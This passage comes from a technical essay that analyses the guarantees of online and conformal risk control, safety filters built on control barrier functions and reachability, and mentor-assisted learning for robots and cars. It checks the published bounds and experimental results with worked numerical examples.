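If p is larger, CVaR is 1. Keeping CVaR at or below a target α < 1 is therefore the same as keeping the mean at or below α(1 − β). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the mean target is 0.0005, which permits 5 full losses in 10,000 rounds before any slack is added. For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, the operator could have set this lower mean target from the start.

The ordinary rule even has a better bound in this case. If c stays at 0, the surrogate loss is loss/(1 − β), and the update to λ is exactly the ordinary rule with a target of α(1 − β) and a learning rate of η/(1 − β). For the robot that starts at 1 metre per second and is safe at a standstill, η = 0.1 becomes a learning rate of 10. The original theorem limits the total loss over 10,000 rounds to at most 5 + 0.1 + 1 = 6.1, so the robot can have at most 6 full losses and a CVaR of at most 0.061.

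Keeping the mean loss within the target of 0.0005 also limits CVaR when losses are graded, because setting c = 0 in the formula shows that CVaR is at most the mean divided by 1 − β. But this can be far too restrictive. If a robot loses 0.01 in every round, its CVaR and mean are both only 0.01, yet that mean is twenty times the target. An adaptive threshold lets this robot keep moving. Learning c therefore lets the system act more boldly when most of its losses are small, but it gives no extra protection against rare full losses.

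As with the ordinary rule, the first correction comes only after the first collision. If c is 0 and the speed limit is 1 metre per second, that collision lowers the limit by almost 10, and the robot stands still for about 1,800 rounds.

### How large is the proven error?

The order 1/√T leaves out the constants, which depend strongly on β. Chen and colleagues prove that the average surrogate loss exceeds α by at most

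C₁√(T + 1)/T + C₂/T

where C₁ = G × [3/4 + 1/(4(1 − β))] and C₂ depends on the starting setting, the learning rate and β. The table gives the C₁ term alone.

| β | C₁ | C₁ term after 10,000 rounds | Rounds until it falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13.7 | 0.14 | 75,000 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 0.29 | 342,000 |
| 0.99 | 2,549 | 25.5 | 2.6 billion |
| 0.999 | 250,499 | 2,505 | 25 trillion |

At β = 0.99, the bound on CVaR after 10,000 rounds is at least 1, so it excludes nothing, because losses are capped at 1. At one round per second, the C₁ term would take about 82 years to fall to 0.05.

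At β = 0.9, the bound does rule out some loss sequences. With a target of 0.05 and the robot's usual settings, CVaR can be at most about 0.385, including the C₂ term and the possible negative regret. If every loss is 0 or 1, this allows up to 385 full losses in 10,000 rounds. With c fixed at 0, the limit is 52 full losses.

These are worst-case constants, and the method did much better in the experiments. In the toxicity test, the C₁ term falls to the size of the target only after about 19,000 rounds. The paper does not give the number of rounds in the test, but the CVaR curves levelled off near the target. For the share portfolio, if daily returns span 30 percentage points, the C₁ term would still allow an excess of about 0.044, more than four times the target, after the roughly 8,800 trading days from 1991 to 2025, but the observed CVaR ended close to 0.01.

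This is encouraging for β between 0.75 and 0.9, the levels that Chen and colleagues tested. They report no results at 0.99, where only 1 round in 100 counts towards the tail and the method has much less data to learn from. Even at the tested levels, good results under a few prearranged shifts do not replace a proof that covers every possible sequence, and such a proof was the reason for using an online guarantee.

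A better proof could tighten the constants. The paper shows that for large T, every method for choosing c has an average regret of at least about 0.4 × √(β/(1 − β))/√T on some sequence. At β = 0.99 and T = 10,000, this is about 0.04, while the proven upper limit on average regret is 0.74. Much of the rest of C₁ comes from an extra factor of 1/(1 − β), which enters when the proof bounds how far λ can fall.

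No proof can guarantee a CVaR target below 1 when β = 1 − 1/T, unless the robot never moves at a speed at which a collision is possible. The worst share is then a single round, so CVaR is the largest loss in the run, and a target below 1 would rule out every full loss, which is what the operator wants. But an opponent can wait until the robot first moves at such a speed and then cause a collision. No losses have occurred by then to make the method slow the robot, and the largest loss is 1 whatever the method does afterwards.

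The constants show the same problem. Near β = 1, C₁ is roughly 1/[4(1 − β)²], so at β = 1 − 1/T, where the tail is a single round, it is about T²/4. For 10,000 rounds that is 25 million, and dividing by √T leaves an error of 250,000, which grows with longer runs. For the C₁ term to shrink as T grows, the number of rounds in the tail must grow faster than T^(3/4), which is 1,000 rounds when T is 10,000. The theorem can therefore control the average of a large group of bad rounds but cannot isolate the worst one.

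### Setting the threshold from past cases

Offline methods choose λ once, from a set of past cases, and assume that new cases resemble them. One such method, *quantile risk control*, proposed by Snell and colleagues in 2022, computes upper limits that hold simultaneously for every quantile of the loss, then averages them over the tail. Its simplest version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between the observed and true cumulative distributions. With n independent cases and 95 per cent confidence, the gap is at most √(ln 40/(2n)) at every loss value.

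With 10,000 cases this is 0.0136. The worst 1.36 per cent of losses could be larger than anything in the data, so the method sets them all to the loss cap. At β = 0.99 the whole tail lies within that 1.36 per cent, so the upper limit on CVaR is the cap itself, even if all 10,000 losses were zero. A second version uses Berk–Jones statistics, which give tighter limits at the extremes.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, propose a less cautious calculation. They estimate CVaR from the sample and add a safety margin based on a normal approximation, as in an ordinary confidence interval. They tested it on 10,000 prompts, using answers from the language model LLaMA 2 7B that were scored for toxicity by software, as in their later work. They used 60 per cent of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to test it, at β = 0.5,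 0.75 and 0.9. Their method and both versions of quantile risk control kept CVaR within the target. Their method came closest to the target, so it rejected fewer answers and needed fewer attempts to find an acceptable one.

The new method's advantage grew with β, and the inequality above explains why. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the gap is 0.0175. If the cap is 1, the gap alone adds about 0.175 to the limit on CVaR at β = 0.9, which already exceeds the strictest target in the test, 0.15.

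The normal approximation avoids this drawback, but it is unreliable for catastrophes that have not yet occurred. If every loss in the sample is zero, the estimate and its margin are both zero, so the method accepts the setting however few cases there are. The theorem excludes such data by assuming that losses vary continuously. Even then, its confidence level is exact only as the number of cases approaches infinity, although the paper's introduction refers to finite-sample guarantees.

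Yeh and colleagues' method, conformal risk training, gives a finite-sample guarantee. It applies the batch rule to the surrogate loss, with a threshold fixed before calibration. If the cases are exchangeable and the loss never falls as λ rises, the CVaR of the next loss is at most the target. Their other version for CVaR allows some losses to rise with λ and others to fall. With α = 0.05, β = 0.99 and a cap of 1, the batch rule needs at least 1/(0.05 × 0.01) − 1 = 1,999 loss-free cases, compared with 19 for a mean target of 0.05.

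Yeh and colleagues tested CVaR control on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network forecast the next day's prices, and λ scaled all the trades. CVaR stayed within the target at all three levels they tried, but the average score, which was mainly profit, fell as the level became more extreme. With a target of 10, the score was 35.6 at β = 0.9, 21.5 at 0.95 and 9.0 at 0.99. Training the forecaster to account for the risk limit raised the average score by between 7 and 23 per cent.

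In six of the nine combinations of target and level, the best threshold averaged 0.1 or less. At thresholds that low, the method did little more than limit the mean of the money-losing outcomes, divided by 1 − β. Yeh and colleagues set the loss cap at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that amount. A price spike larger than any in those data could break the guarantee.

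The table summarizes what each method needs to support a CVaR target of 0.05 at β = 0.99, if no case so far has had a loss and the cap is 1.

| Method | Assumption about the data | What it guarantees | Loss-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile risk control, simplest version | Independent draws from one distribution | CVaR is within the target, with 95% confidence | 7.4 million |
| Conformal tail risk control | The same, with continuous losses | The same, but only in the limit of many cases | No minimum |
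| Conformal risk training | Exchangeable cases, monotone losses | CVaR of the next loss is within the target | 1,999 |
| Online CVaR control | None about how the data arise | CVaR of the finished run is within the target plus an error of order 1/√T | Not applicable |

The stronger assumptions let offline methods support a claim about future cases, and conformal risk training needs far fewer cases to do this than the online bound needs rounds. But the claim may fail when conditions change. Chen and colleagues note this about their offline theorem, which covers only prompts from the same population as the calibration data.

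A tail target, like a target for the mean, pools different kinds of decisions. For the robot that passes a school gate 100 times in 10,000 rounds, a CVaR target of 0.05 at β = 0.99 cuts the permitted collisions there from 100 to 5. But if the robot passes the gate only five times, the target still allows a collision on every visit. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for offline limits on value-at-risk. A medical system can meet its limit over all patients but fail to meet it for those it sends to surgery, because safer treatments offset the failures. The paper's method calibrates a separate threshold for each action, so that the limit holds among the cases where the system chooses that action. It works for a finite list of actions, such as a set of treatments.

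Small risks per round still add up over a long run. A CVaR of at most 0.05 at β = 0.99 limits the probability of a full loss to 0.0005 per round. At that limit, the chance of at least one full loss over 10,000 independent rounds is 99.3 per cent.

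## Can a hard constraint be placed on top of an average target?

Targets for the mean and for CVaR both allow some harm in any single round. An operator who cannot accept even one collision needs a *hard constraint*, a condition that holds in every round. A system can have both a hard constraint and an average target if they apply to different losses. A car might have a hard constraint against hitting walls and an average target for routine losses such as harsh braking. Keeping the constraint hard is difficult, because several published methods let the average target loosen it.

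### Braking before the wall

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from a speed of v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 metres here. At 30 metres from the wall, the car hasn't touched anything, but it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even if it brakes fully. A safety filter therefore has to replace the car's planned action while the wall is still at least 40 metres away.

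The filter does this by keeping the car in an *invariant safe set*, a set of states in which some available action always keeps the car inside the set. For a car at distance d from the wall, the set contains every state with

d ≥ v²/10

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate. A car on the edge of the set therefore stays on the edge and stops just as it reaches the wall.

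Nagumo's theorem gives the general test. A system stays in a closed set exactly when its direction of motion never points out of the set at the edge. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use the theorem to explain *control barrier functions*, which turn this test into a limit on each action. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h = d − v²/10, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The filter allows an acceleration u only if h falls no faster than k × h per second, where k is a positive constant. For the car this works out as

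u ≤ 5 × (k × h/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, h is 20. With k = 0.5 the car must already brake at half force, with k = 1 it may hold its speed, and with k = 2 it may still accelerate. At h = 0 the car must brake fully whatever k is. The larger k is, the later and harder the filter intervenes. The filter picks the allowed action closest to the one the car's ordinary controller proposed.

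Few systems have a safe set that a short formula can describe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead computes the set by giving each state a value, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from then on. If the margin is the distance to the wall, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has a value of 20 when it is 60 metres away, because it can stop with 20 metres to spare. At 30 metres, its value is −10, because it needs 10 more metres to stop. The method works backwards from failure, setting each state's value to the smaller of its present margin and the best value the system can reach in the next step.

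This computation grows quickly with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and five variables need 10 billion. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit for a full grid at about five variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate the values, but the approximation is not guaranteed to be correct.

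### Filter first, then λ

In the layered design, the filter removes every action that would leave the safe set, and the average controller chooses only among the rest. Suppose the car acts in rounds of half a second. Its engineers have established that the brakes take off at least 4 metres per second every second on any road it will use, and that its distance sensor errs by at most 2 metres. Each round then goes as follows:

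1. The filter works out which actions would still let the car stop afterwards. At 20 metres per second, holding speed for the round uses 10 metres, stopping from there takes up to 50, and the sensor may overstate the distance by 2. The car may hold its speed only if the sensor reads at least 62 metres.
2. The average controller uses λ to choose among the allowed actions. It might choose the highest allowed speed that does not exceed λ.
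3. If no other action passes the check, the car brakes fully.
4. The car records its routine loss, and the usual rule updates λ.

With this check, a car that starts in the safe set never hits the wall. If an action passes the check, the car can still stop in the next round. If the next proposal fails, the car brakes, and it has room to do so because it is still in the safe set. The same reasoning applies in every later round. It doesn't involve λ, so the constraint holds even if an opponent chooses λ.

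The average guarantee also holds for the routine loss, as long as eventual safety holds with the filter in place. The operator can count each emergency braking as a routine loss of 1, so that λ falls when the filter intervenes. If a cautious λ prevents these interventions at once, the settings that allowed the delivery robot 111 collisions in 10,000 rounds allow the car 111 emergency brakings and no collisions. The loss cap can stay at 1 because the filter already excludes anything worse. The designer should also cap λ, as with the delivery robot.

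This guarantee depends on the model of the dynamics, the bounds on disturbances and errors, and a backup action being available in every round. If ice reduces braking to 2 metres per second every second, a car that passed the check 60 metres from the wall hits it at about 14 metres per second. If the brakes fail, the car has no backup action.

Sensor errors can also exceed their bound. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* for vehicles that must estimate their own position. They add a margin to the barrier constraint and prove that the safe set remains invariant if the estimation error is small enough for that margin. The error limit also depends on how sharply the controller reacts to a change in the estimate. For larger errors, they prove invariance only for a larger set that extends past the intended edge. If the car's sensor overstates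 the distance by 5 metres instead of 2, the car needs 3 metres more to stop than it has and hits the wall at about 5 metres per second.

Daş and colleagues also adjust the margin during the run. They sample positions near the current estimate, measure how much the controller's output varies among them, and choose the margin that keeps the inflation small. This step approximates the theorem's bound, because a finite sample can miss the worst position.

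### When λ enters the constraint

Huriot and Sibai combine barrier functions with the average rule in a different way. Their robot has a barrier constraint for each nearby pedestrian, based on a prediction of where that person will walk. The method adds λ to the constraint itself, so a larger λ loosens it. For the car, the constraint would become

u ≤ 5 × [(k × h + λ)/v − 1]

When the car is on the edge of the safe set at 20 metres per second, λ = 2 allows it to brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, after which it can no longer stop in time. With λ = −2, the car must brake at 5.5 m/s², which its brakes cannot do, so no action is allowed. The average rule raises λ after good rounds, so a long quiet period could remove the protection that the barrier function provides.

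The loss in this method measures the gap between the constraint the robot used and the one it would have used if it had known the pedestrians' real paths. The theorem limits the average gap, after each gap is transformed to fit a fixed range. Huriot and Sibai state that this limit does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

They tested the method on drone footage of pedestrians, using several targets for the average loss. A negative target makes the constraint stricter on average than the true constraint.

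| Setting | Frames in collision | Minimum distance | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target −0.4 | 0 | 4.10 | 19.2 |
| Target −0.2 | 0 | 4.10 | 19.2 |
| Target 0 | 4 | 0.90 | 19.2 |
| Target 0.2 | 0 | 1.64 | 18.6 |
| Target 0.4 | 18 | 0.48 | 14.6 |
| No adaptation, predicted paths | 14 | 0.83 | 13.9 |
| No adaptation, true paths | 13 | 0.78 | 13.9 |

The average loss came close to its target in every adaptive run, but the number of collision frames did not rise steadily with the target. Runs with the strictest settings avoided collisions but took 38 per cent longer than the runs without adaptation.

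The robot in the last row knew exactly where every pedestrian would go and still spent 13 frames in collision. Huriot and Sibai attribute this to tracking errors. The constraint was valid for an idealized robot that could change velocity instantly, but a separate controller needed time to bring this robot to the safe velocity the filter chose.

Kim and colleagues also change the constraint during a run by adjusting parameters like k, but their method accepts a new value only if the system would stay safe with it over a short predicted future. If every accepted value really passes this test, and the next update comes before the predicted period ends, the system remains safe throughout.

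In practice the test uses a group of neural networks, so its result is a statistical judgement. The method rejects a prediction when the networks' outputs differ too much. Kim and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 95 per cent of ordinary runs stay below it throughout. This limits how often the method rejects predictions in familiar situations, but not how often the networks make similar wrong predictions in unfamiliar ones.

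### Error bounds that hold only on average

Engineers may not know a worst-case figure for the brakes or the sensor. An adaptive conformal method can instead compute an error bound from recent errors, and the filter can allow only actions whose predicted margin is at least as large as that bound. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* uses this kind of filter. If an allowed action's real margin is negative, the prediction was off by more than the bound. Every violation is therefore a case where the error bound was too small, so limiting those cases also limits violations.

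With a target of 1 per cent, about 100 of 10,000 rounds fall outside the model. Most misses may be harmless because the car is far from any wall, but they can cluster on an icy road, where the car has the least room for error. Rounds without a miss also shrink the error bound, so it will eventually fail even if the original bound never did.

One miss can also invalidate the proof for every later round, because the argument for the layered design assumes that the car can still stop after each round. Once a miss lets the car leave the safe set, even full braking cannot prevent the crash.

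To protect a whole run, all of its error bounds must hold at once. The *union bound* gives a simple way to arrange this. The chance that at least one of 10,000 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. To cover the run with 95 per cent probability, the operator can therefore allow each round a failure chance of

0.05/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

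The batch conformal method takes its error bound from a list of past errors. With n past errors, the chance that a new one exceeds them all can be as high as 1/(n + 1). The operator therefore needs at least 199,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many, the bound must be the largest of their errors.

Each round must also be exchangeable with the calibration cases. This is doubtful for a car, because its position in one round depends on its position in the round before, and the filter's actions change which situations the car meets.

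Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating each complete run as a single case and using only its highest value to set their disagreement threshold. If the car's operator did the same with prediction errors, 19 runs would be enough for 95 per cent coverage. At 10,000 rounds each, those runs contain 190,000 rounds, so the operator saves very little data. The advantage is that the method requires a weaker assumption. The new run must be exchangeable with the 19 earlier ones, but the rounds within a run may depend on each other in any way. Even then, the error bound may fail at some point in one run out of 20.

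### ACoFi

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies an adaptive error bound to a learned reachability value. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai call the method adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi) and describe its guarantee as soft rather than hard.

The system's only input is camera images. One neural network compresses them, and another estimates the safety value of each proposed action. An ordinary filter switches to a learned backup policy when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. ACoFi adds a margin to that threshold. After each step, it computes the value again from the new image. If the earlier estimate was too high by more than the margin, ACoFi records a miss and widens the margin. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite, which forces a switch to the backup.

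The proof limits the long-run share of misses to a chosen target, α. But both the estimate and the value used to check it come from learned networks. If the networks do not detect a glass wall, the value stays high and ACoFi counts no miss, even as the car drives into the glass. The theorem therefore limits only errors in the learned safety value, and the number of these errors may differ greatly from the number of actual failures.

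The paper also concludes that, in the long run, the ordinary controller will meet the safety condition in at least a share 1 − α of the steps it controls. This doesn't follow, because α limits misses as a share of all steps, including those under the backup. In one experiment with α = 0.2, the backup controlled 424 of 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted misses fell in the other 576, the miss rate there would be 35 per cent.

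The first experiment used a simulated car that moves forward at a set speed and can only steer. Its ordinary controller headed for a goal and ignored two obstacles on the way. In each of 16 runs, the car had to reach the goal five times. The researchers trained the filter on undisturbed driving, then tested it with random changes to the speed, the steering or both. They set α to 0.2 and counted a step as unsafe if the learned value was 0.1 or less. The table gives averages per run, and each run lasted about 600 steps.

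| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold in all four conditions, and the car always reached its goal five times. The theorem cannot explain an average of 2.4 unsafe steps or fewer, because a target of 0.2 would allow about 120 misses in 600 steps.

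The second, harder experiment used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tests for safe learning. A car had to reach a series of goals among fixed hazards and movable cubes, again using only images. Each policy had 25 runs of 1,000 steps, and here a step counted as unsafe if its learned value was below zero.

| Policy | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
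| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

In a setting where the learned values are often wrong, ACoFi at α = 0.1 had one seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and used the backup only slightly more. But in 2 per cent of steps, the car was still in a state that its filter classified as unsafe. The tables count steps with a low learned value, so they don't show how often the car hit something.

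### Budgets for violations and tests of whole runs

*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference* gives up the hard constraint. It calls strict invariance the gold standard but argues that systems with unknown, changing dynamics often cannot achieve it. It replaces invariance with two long-run "risk budgets". The frequency of constraint violations is at most α, and their average cost is at most α/β, where β sets how strongly the method reacts to severity. The paper caps the cost of any violation at 1, so the cost budget has the same weakness as any other average of capped losses.

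The methods were tested in runs of 10,000 steps on MountainCar, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must climb a hill. With a target of 1 per cent, the ordinary adaptive method had violations in 0.89 per cent of steps and the cost-aware method in 0.30 per cent. With a target of 10 per cent, the figures were 5.98 and 1.53 per cent. The cost-aware method is clearly better at the same target, but 0.30 per cent is still about 30 violations in a run.

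The proof also assumes that an allowed action exists in every state the system reaches. The paper suggests ensuring this with a backup, such as emergency braking or hovering, designed to satisfy the constraints under worst-case uncertainty. Such a backup is also the main component of a hard filter. Without one, engineers cannot rely on the assumption behind the average guarantee.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, come closer to a claim about real failures because they test the finished system over complete runs. They train five reachability networks and give each a conformal margin, then run the whole system from randomly chosen starting states and count the runs in which it fails at any point. If new starting states come from the same distribution, this count gives a valid confidence limit on the chance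 that a run fails, even if the learned values are wrong.

The simulated task was to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Over 50 trials, the unfiltered controller crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of runs. With a single network as the filter, the rate was between 2 and 22 per cent. With all five networks together, it was 4 per cent, or two failures in 50 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12 per cent.

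Combining the networks made the system less vulnerable to one poor network, but the combination did not beat the best single network. The combined filter lets the ordinary controller continue if at least one network rates the next state as safe after subtracting its margin. Each margin may be too small in 6 per cent of cases. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the five is too small could be as high as 30 per cent, so using five networks in this way does not give a stronger guarantee than using one.

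### What the filter costs

The car has to drive as if the worst case allowed by its model might happen at any moment. If its engineers cannot rule out ice and must assume that the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the filter no longer allows 20 metres per second when the sensor reads 62 metres. It allows at most about 14.5, even on a dry road. In the Safety Gymnasium experiment, every filter cut the number of goals reached from almost six to about one. ACoFi's loss of up to 30 per cent is small by comparison, but it is measured against the fixed threshold, which had already cut most of the goals.

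There may also be no action that the filter allows. Suppose a designer requires the car to stay at least one second's driving from the wall. If the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, it would have to brake four times as hard as it can to stay in this safe set. Kim and colleagues point out that many plausible safe sets fail in this way once the limits of the motors and brakes are taken into account. Constraints can also conflict, as when two pedestrians approach a robot from opposite sides.

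A program must still do something when no action satisfies its constraints. Huriot and Sibai suggest raising λ until an action becomes available, but note that this may affect the guarantee. In one of their scenes, faster learning reduced collisions, but the constraints became impossible to satisfy at learning rates above 1, so the operator could not simply choose the fastest rate.

Switching to the backup can also cause harm. In the overtaking test, the network with the largest margin had the highest failure rate, 22 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it switched too early, into situations that its backup policy had rarely met in training. Their evidence doesn't rule out another explanation. A network gets a large margin when its estimates are poor, and its backup policy may have been poor for the same reason. Under either explanation, a backup can be relied on only in states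 where someone has shown that it works.

Stopping may be unsafe even with perfect brakes. Suppose a lorry is following the car 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes a second to react. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the lorry hits the car two and a half seconds after the car starts to brake. Hovering may also be unsafe for a drone, because its battery eventually runs out. The safe set must therefore account for the lorry's position or the battery's charge, and each added variable makes the set harder to compute.

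If the model included the lorry, the filter would have to slow the car earlier and more gently, before the wall and the lorry together left it no harmless action. This works only if the designer has thought of the lorry. For situations the model doesn't cover, the system needs a fallback from outside the model, such as a person who can take over in time.

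## Can a learning system avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help?

A person who can take over also knows things that the robot cannot safely find out for itself. A robot that learns only by trying actions discovers that an action is fatal by taking it, and its record doesn't show which untried actions are fatal. Engineers can build some of this knowledge into a safety filter. But *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that human knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to formalize, which makes it attractive to let the system consult a person while it runs.

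Suppose the delivery robot can call a remote operator. If it calls in every round, the operator is driving it. To be useful, the robot must call less and less often and still survive.

### Learning from a mentor

Plaut and colleagues call the person a *mentor*. In each round the robot sees its situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the robot does that. As before, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the chance of surviving the run is the product of these payoffs.

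The robot never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. It therefore learns nothing from a round without a loss, whereas the update rule for λ allows more risk after every such round.

Its regret is

regret = (mentor's chance of surviving the run) − (robot's chance of surviving the run)

where both face the same sequence of situations. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to go to zero as runs get longer, and the share of rounds with a question to do the same.

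### Sublinear and subconstant regret

Plaut and colleagues require *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. They reject the usual aim of *sublinear* regret, which only requires the total to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The table compares the two when the mentor is always safe and the robot's total hazard is spread evenly over T rounds.

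| Total hazard | Hazard per round, T = 10,000 | Survival, T = 10,000 | Survival, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T (sublinear) | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically zero |
| 1 (constant) | 0.0001 | 37% | 37% |
| 1/√T (subconstant) | 0.000001 | 99% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the average hazard falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as the run gets longer, but the robot's ruin becomes even more certain.

The two survival figures in the last row belong to two different robots. The chance that a catastrophe has already happened cannot fall during a single run, but the robot set up for a million rounds has the higher survival figure because it is more careful from the start than the one set up for 10,000. The robot therefore has to know the length of its run in advance.

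Plaut and colleagues (2025) say that a standard technique removes the need to know the length of the run in advance. The robot plans for a short run, then starts again with a plan twice as long whenever the time is up. This doubling cannot preserve subconstant regret, because a robot that doesn't know the length of its run behaves the same way in its first 10,000 rounds whatever comes later. Its total risk after a million rounds is therefore at least as large as after 10,000. Doubling can still keep the total below a fixed limit, and a long first plan makes that limit small, which may be all an operator needs.

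### Why asking rarely is not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which a learner asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, then, the learner is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof constructs a world in which advice about one situation reveals little about others. A number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, such as the robot's position along a street, and the robot can pass people on the left or the right. The street is divided into many equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which side is perfectly safe and which is slightly dangerous. The danger on the wrong side is zero at both ends of the section and highest in the middle, so the risk never jumps between neighbouring positions. An answer in one section gives no information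 about any other.

In a run of 100 million rounds with a million sections, 10,000 questions reach at most 1 per cent of the sections. Everywhere else the robot can only guess, so it is on the wrong side about half the time. If the danger rises as steeply as the proof allows, each round on the wrong side carries an average hazard of one in 4 million. Almost 50 million such rounds bring the total hazard to about 12, which leaves a chance of survival of about four in a million.

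The construction needs more sections than questions, because otherwise the robot could ask in every section. It also needs far fewer sections than rounds. If every round had its own section, the danger in each would be so small that even a robot that always guessed wrong would have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving. Both conditions can be met as long as the share of rounds in which the robot asks goes to zero. Knowing every future situation in advance would not help the robot, because it still wouldn't know which side is safe.

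### Two conditions that make it enough

The street has no pattern that connects its sections. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor does follow a pattern. The mentor must have a fixed policy from a class known to the robot, and that class must be *learnable* in either of two senses.

In the stricter sense, even an opponent who chooses every situation can force only a limited number of wrong predictions on the best learner (the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*). Some very simple classes fail. Suppose the mentor slows down whenever the nearest person is closer than some fixed distance, which the robot does not know. The opponent can keep presenting distances halfway between the largest at which the mentor is known to slow down and the smallest at which they are known not to. Each time, some threshold between those two distances makes the robot's prediction wrong,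 and the opponent can continue indefinitely because the gap between them never closes.

The weaker sense is finite *VC dimension*, which means the class can produce every possible combination of actions only on sets of situations up to some fixed size. Thresholds have finite VC dimension. Under this weaker condition, the situations must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated, so that few of them fall into the shrinking gap.

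The other condition, *local generalization*, requires that an action the mentor chose in one situation be almost as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there. The two actions' chances of catastrophe may differ by at most L times the distance between the situations, where L is a constant that the robot does not need to know.

The algorithm uses both conditions. Before the run, the robot draws up a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates the mentor's class and gives each the same weight. It also sets a distance limit, r. Each round then goes as follows:

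1. With a small fixed probability, the robot makes a spot check. It asks the mentor, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that this candidate proposes.
3. It searches its record for a situation within distance r in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds the situation to its record.

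The spot checks limit how often the robot's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance limit caps what each difference can cost. Together they give

regret ≤ (number of differing choices) × L × r

Suppose L is 0.01 per metre and r is 0.1 metres. Each differing choice then adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, and 50 of them add at most 0.05. The robot sets a smaller r for longer runs, so that the bound on the total goes to zero even though the number of differing choices grows.

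Neither part would work alone. On the street, each wrong guess did little harm, but the robot never stopped making them. Spot checks alone would make wrong guesses rare, but any one of them could be fatal.

### How many questions it takes

Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for situations described by a single number, with bounds that contain no hidden constants. The algorithm divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half without an answer. This method handles the unknown threshold even against an opponent. The table shows one choice of settings, with distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, L = 1, and a mentor who is always safe.

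| Rounds | Most questions | Share of rounds | Highest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 million | 158,000 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 5 million | 5% | 0.04% |

These figures limit the chance of any catastrophe during the whole run, which the average guarantee does not. But at one round per second, the system in the last row could still ask a question every 20 seconds for more than three years.

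The number of questions grows much faster when a situation takes more numbers to describe, because the mentor's answers have to cover a space with more dimensions. With n numbers, the general algorithm's bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T rounds. For n = 10, halving the bound takes about 4 trillion times as many rounds. The 2025 paper improves the exponent to −1/(2n+2), which reduces this to about 4 million times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that such rates are barely sublinear and suggest starting the learner with a set of recorded examples. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so a practical robot would need a much more compact description of its surroundings.

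### When advice does not transfer

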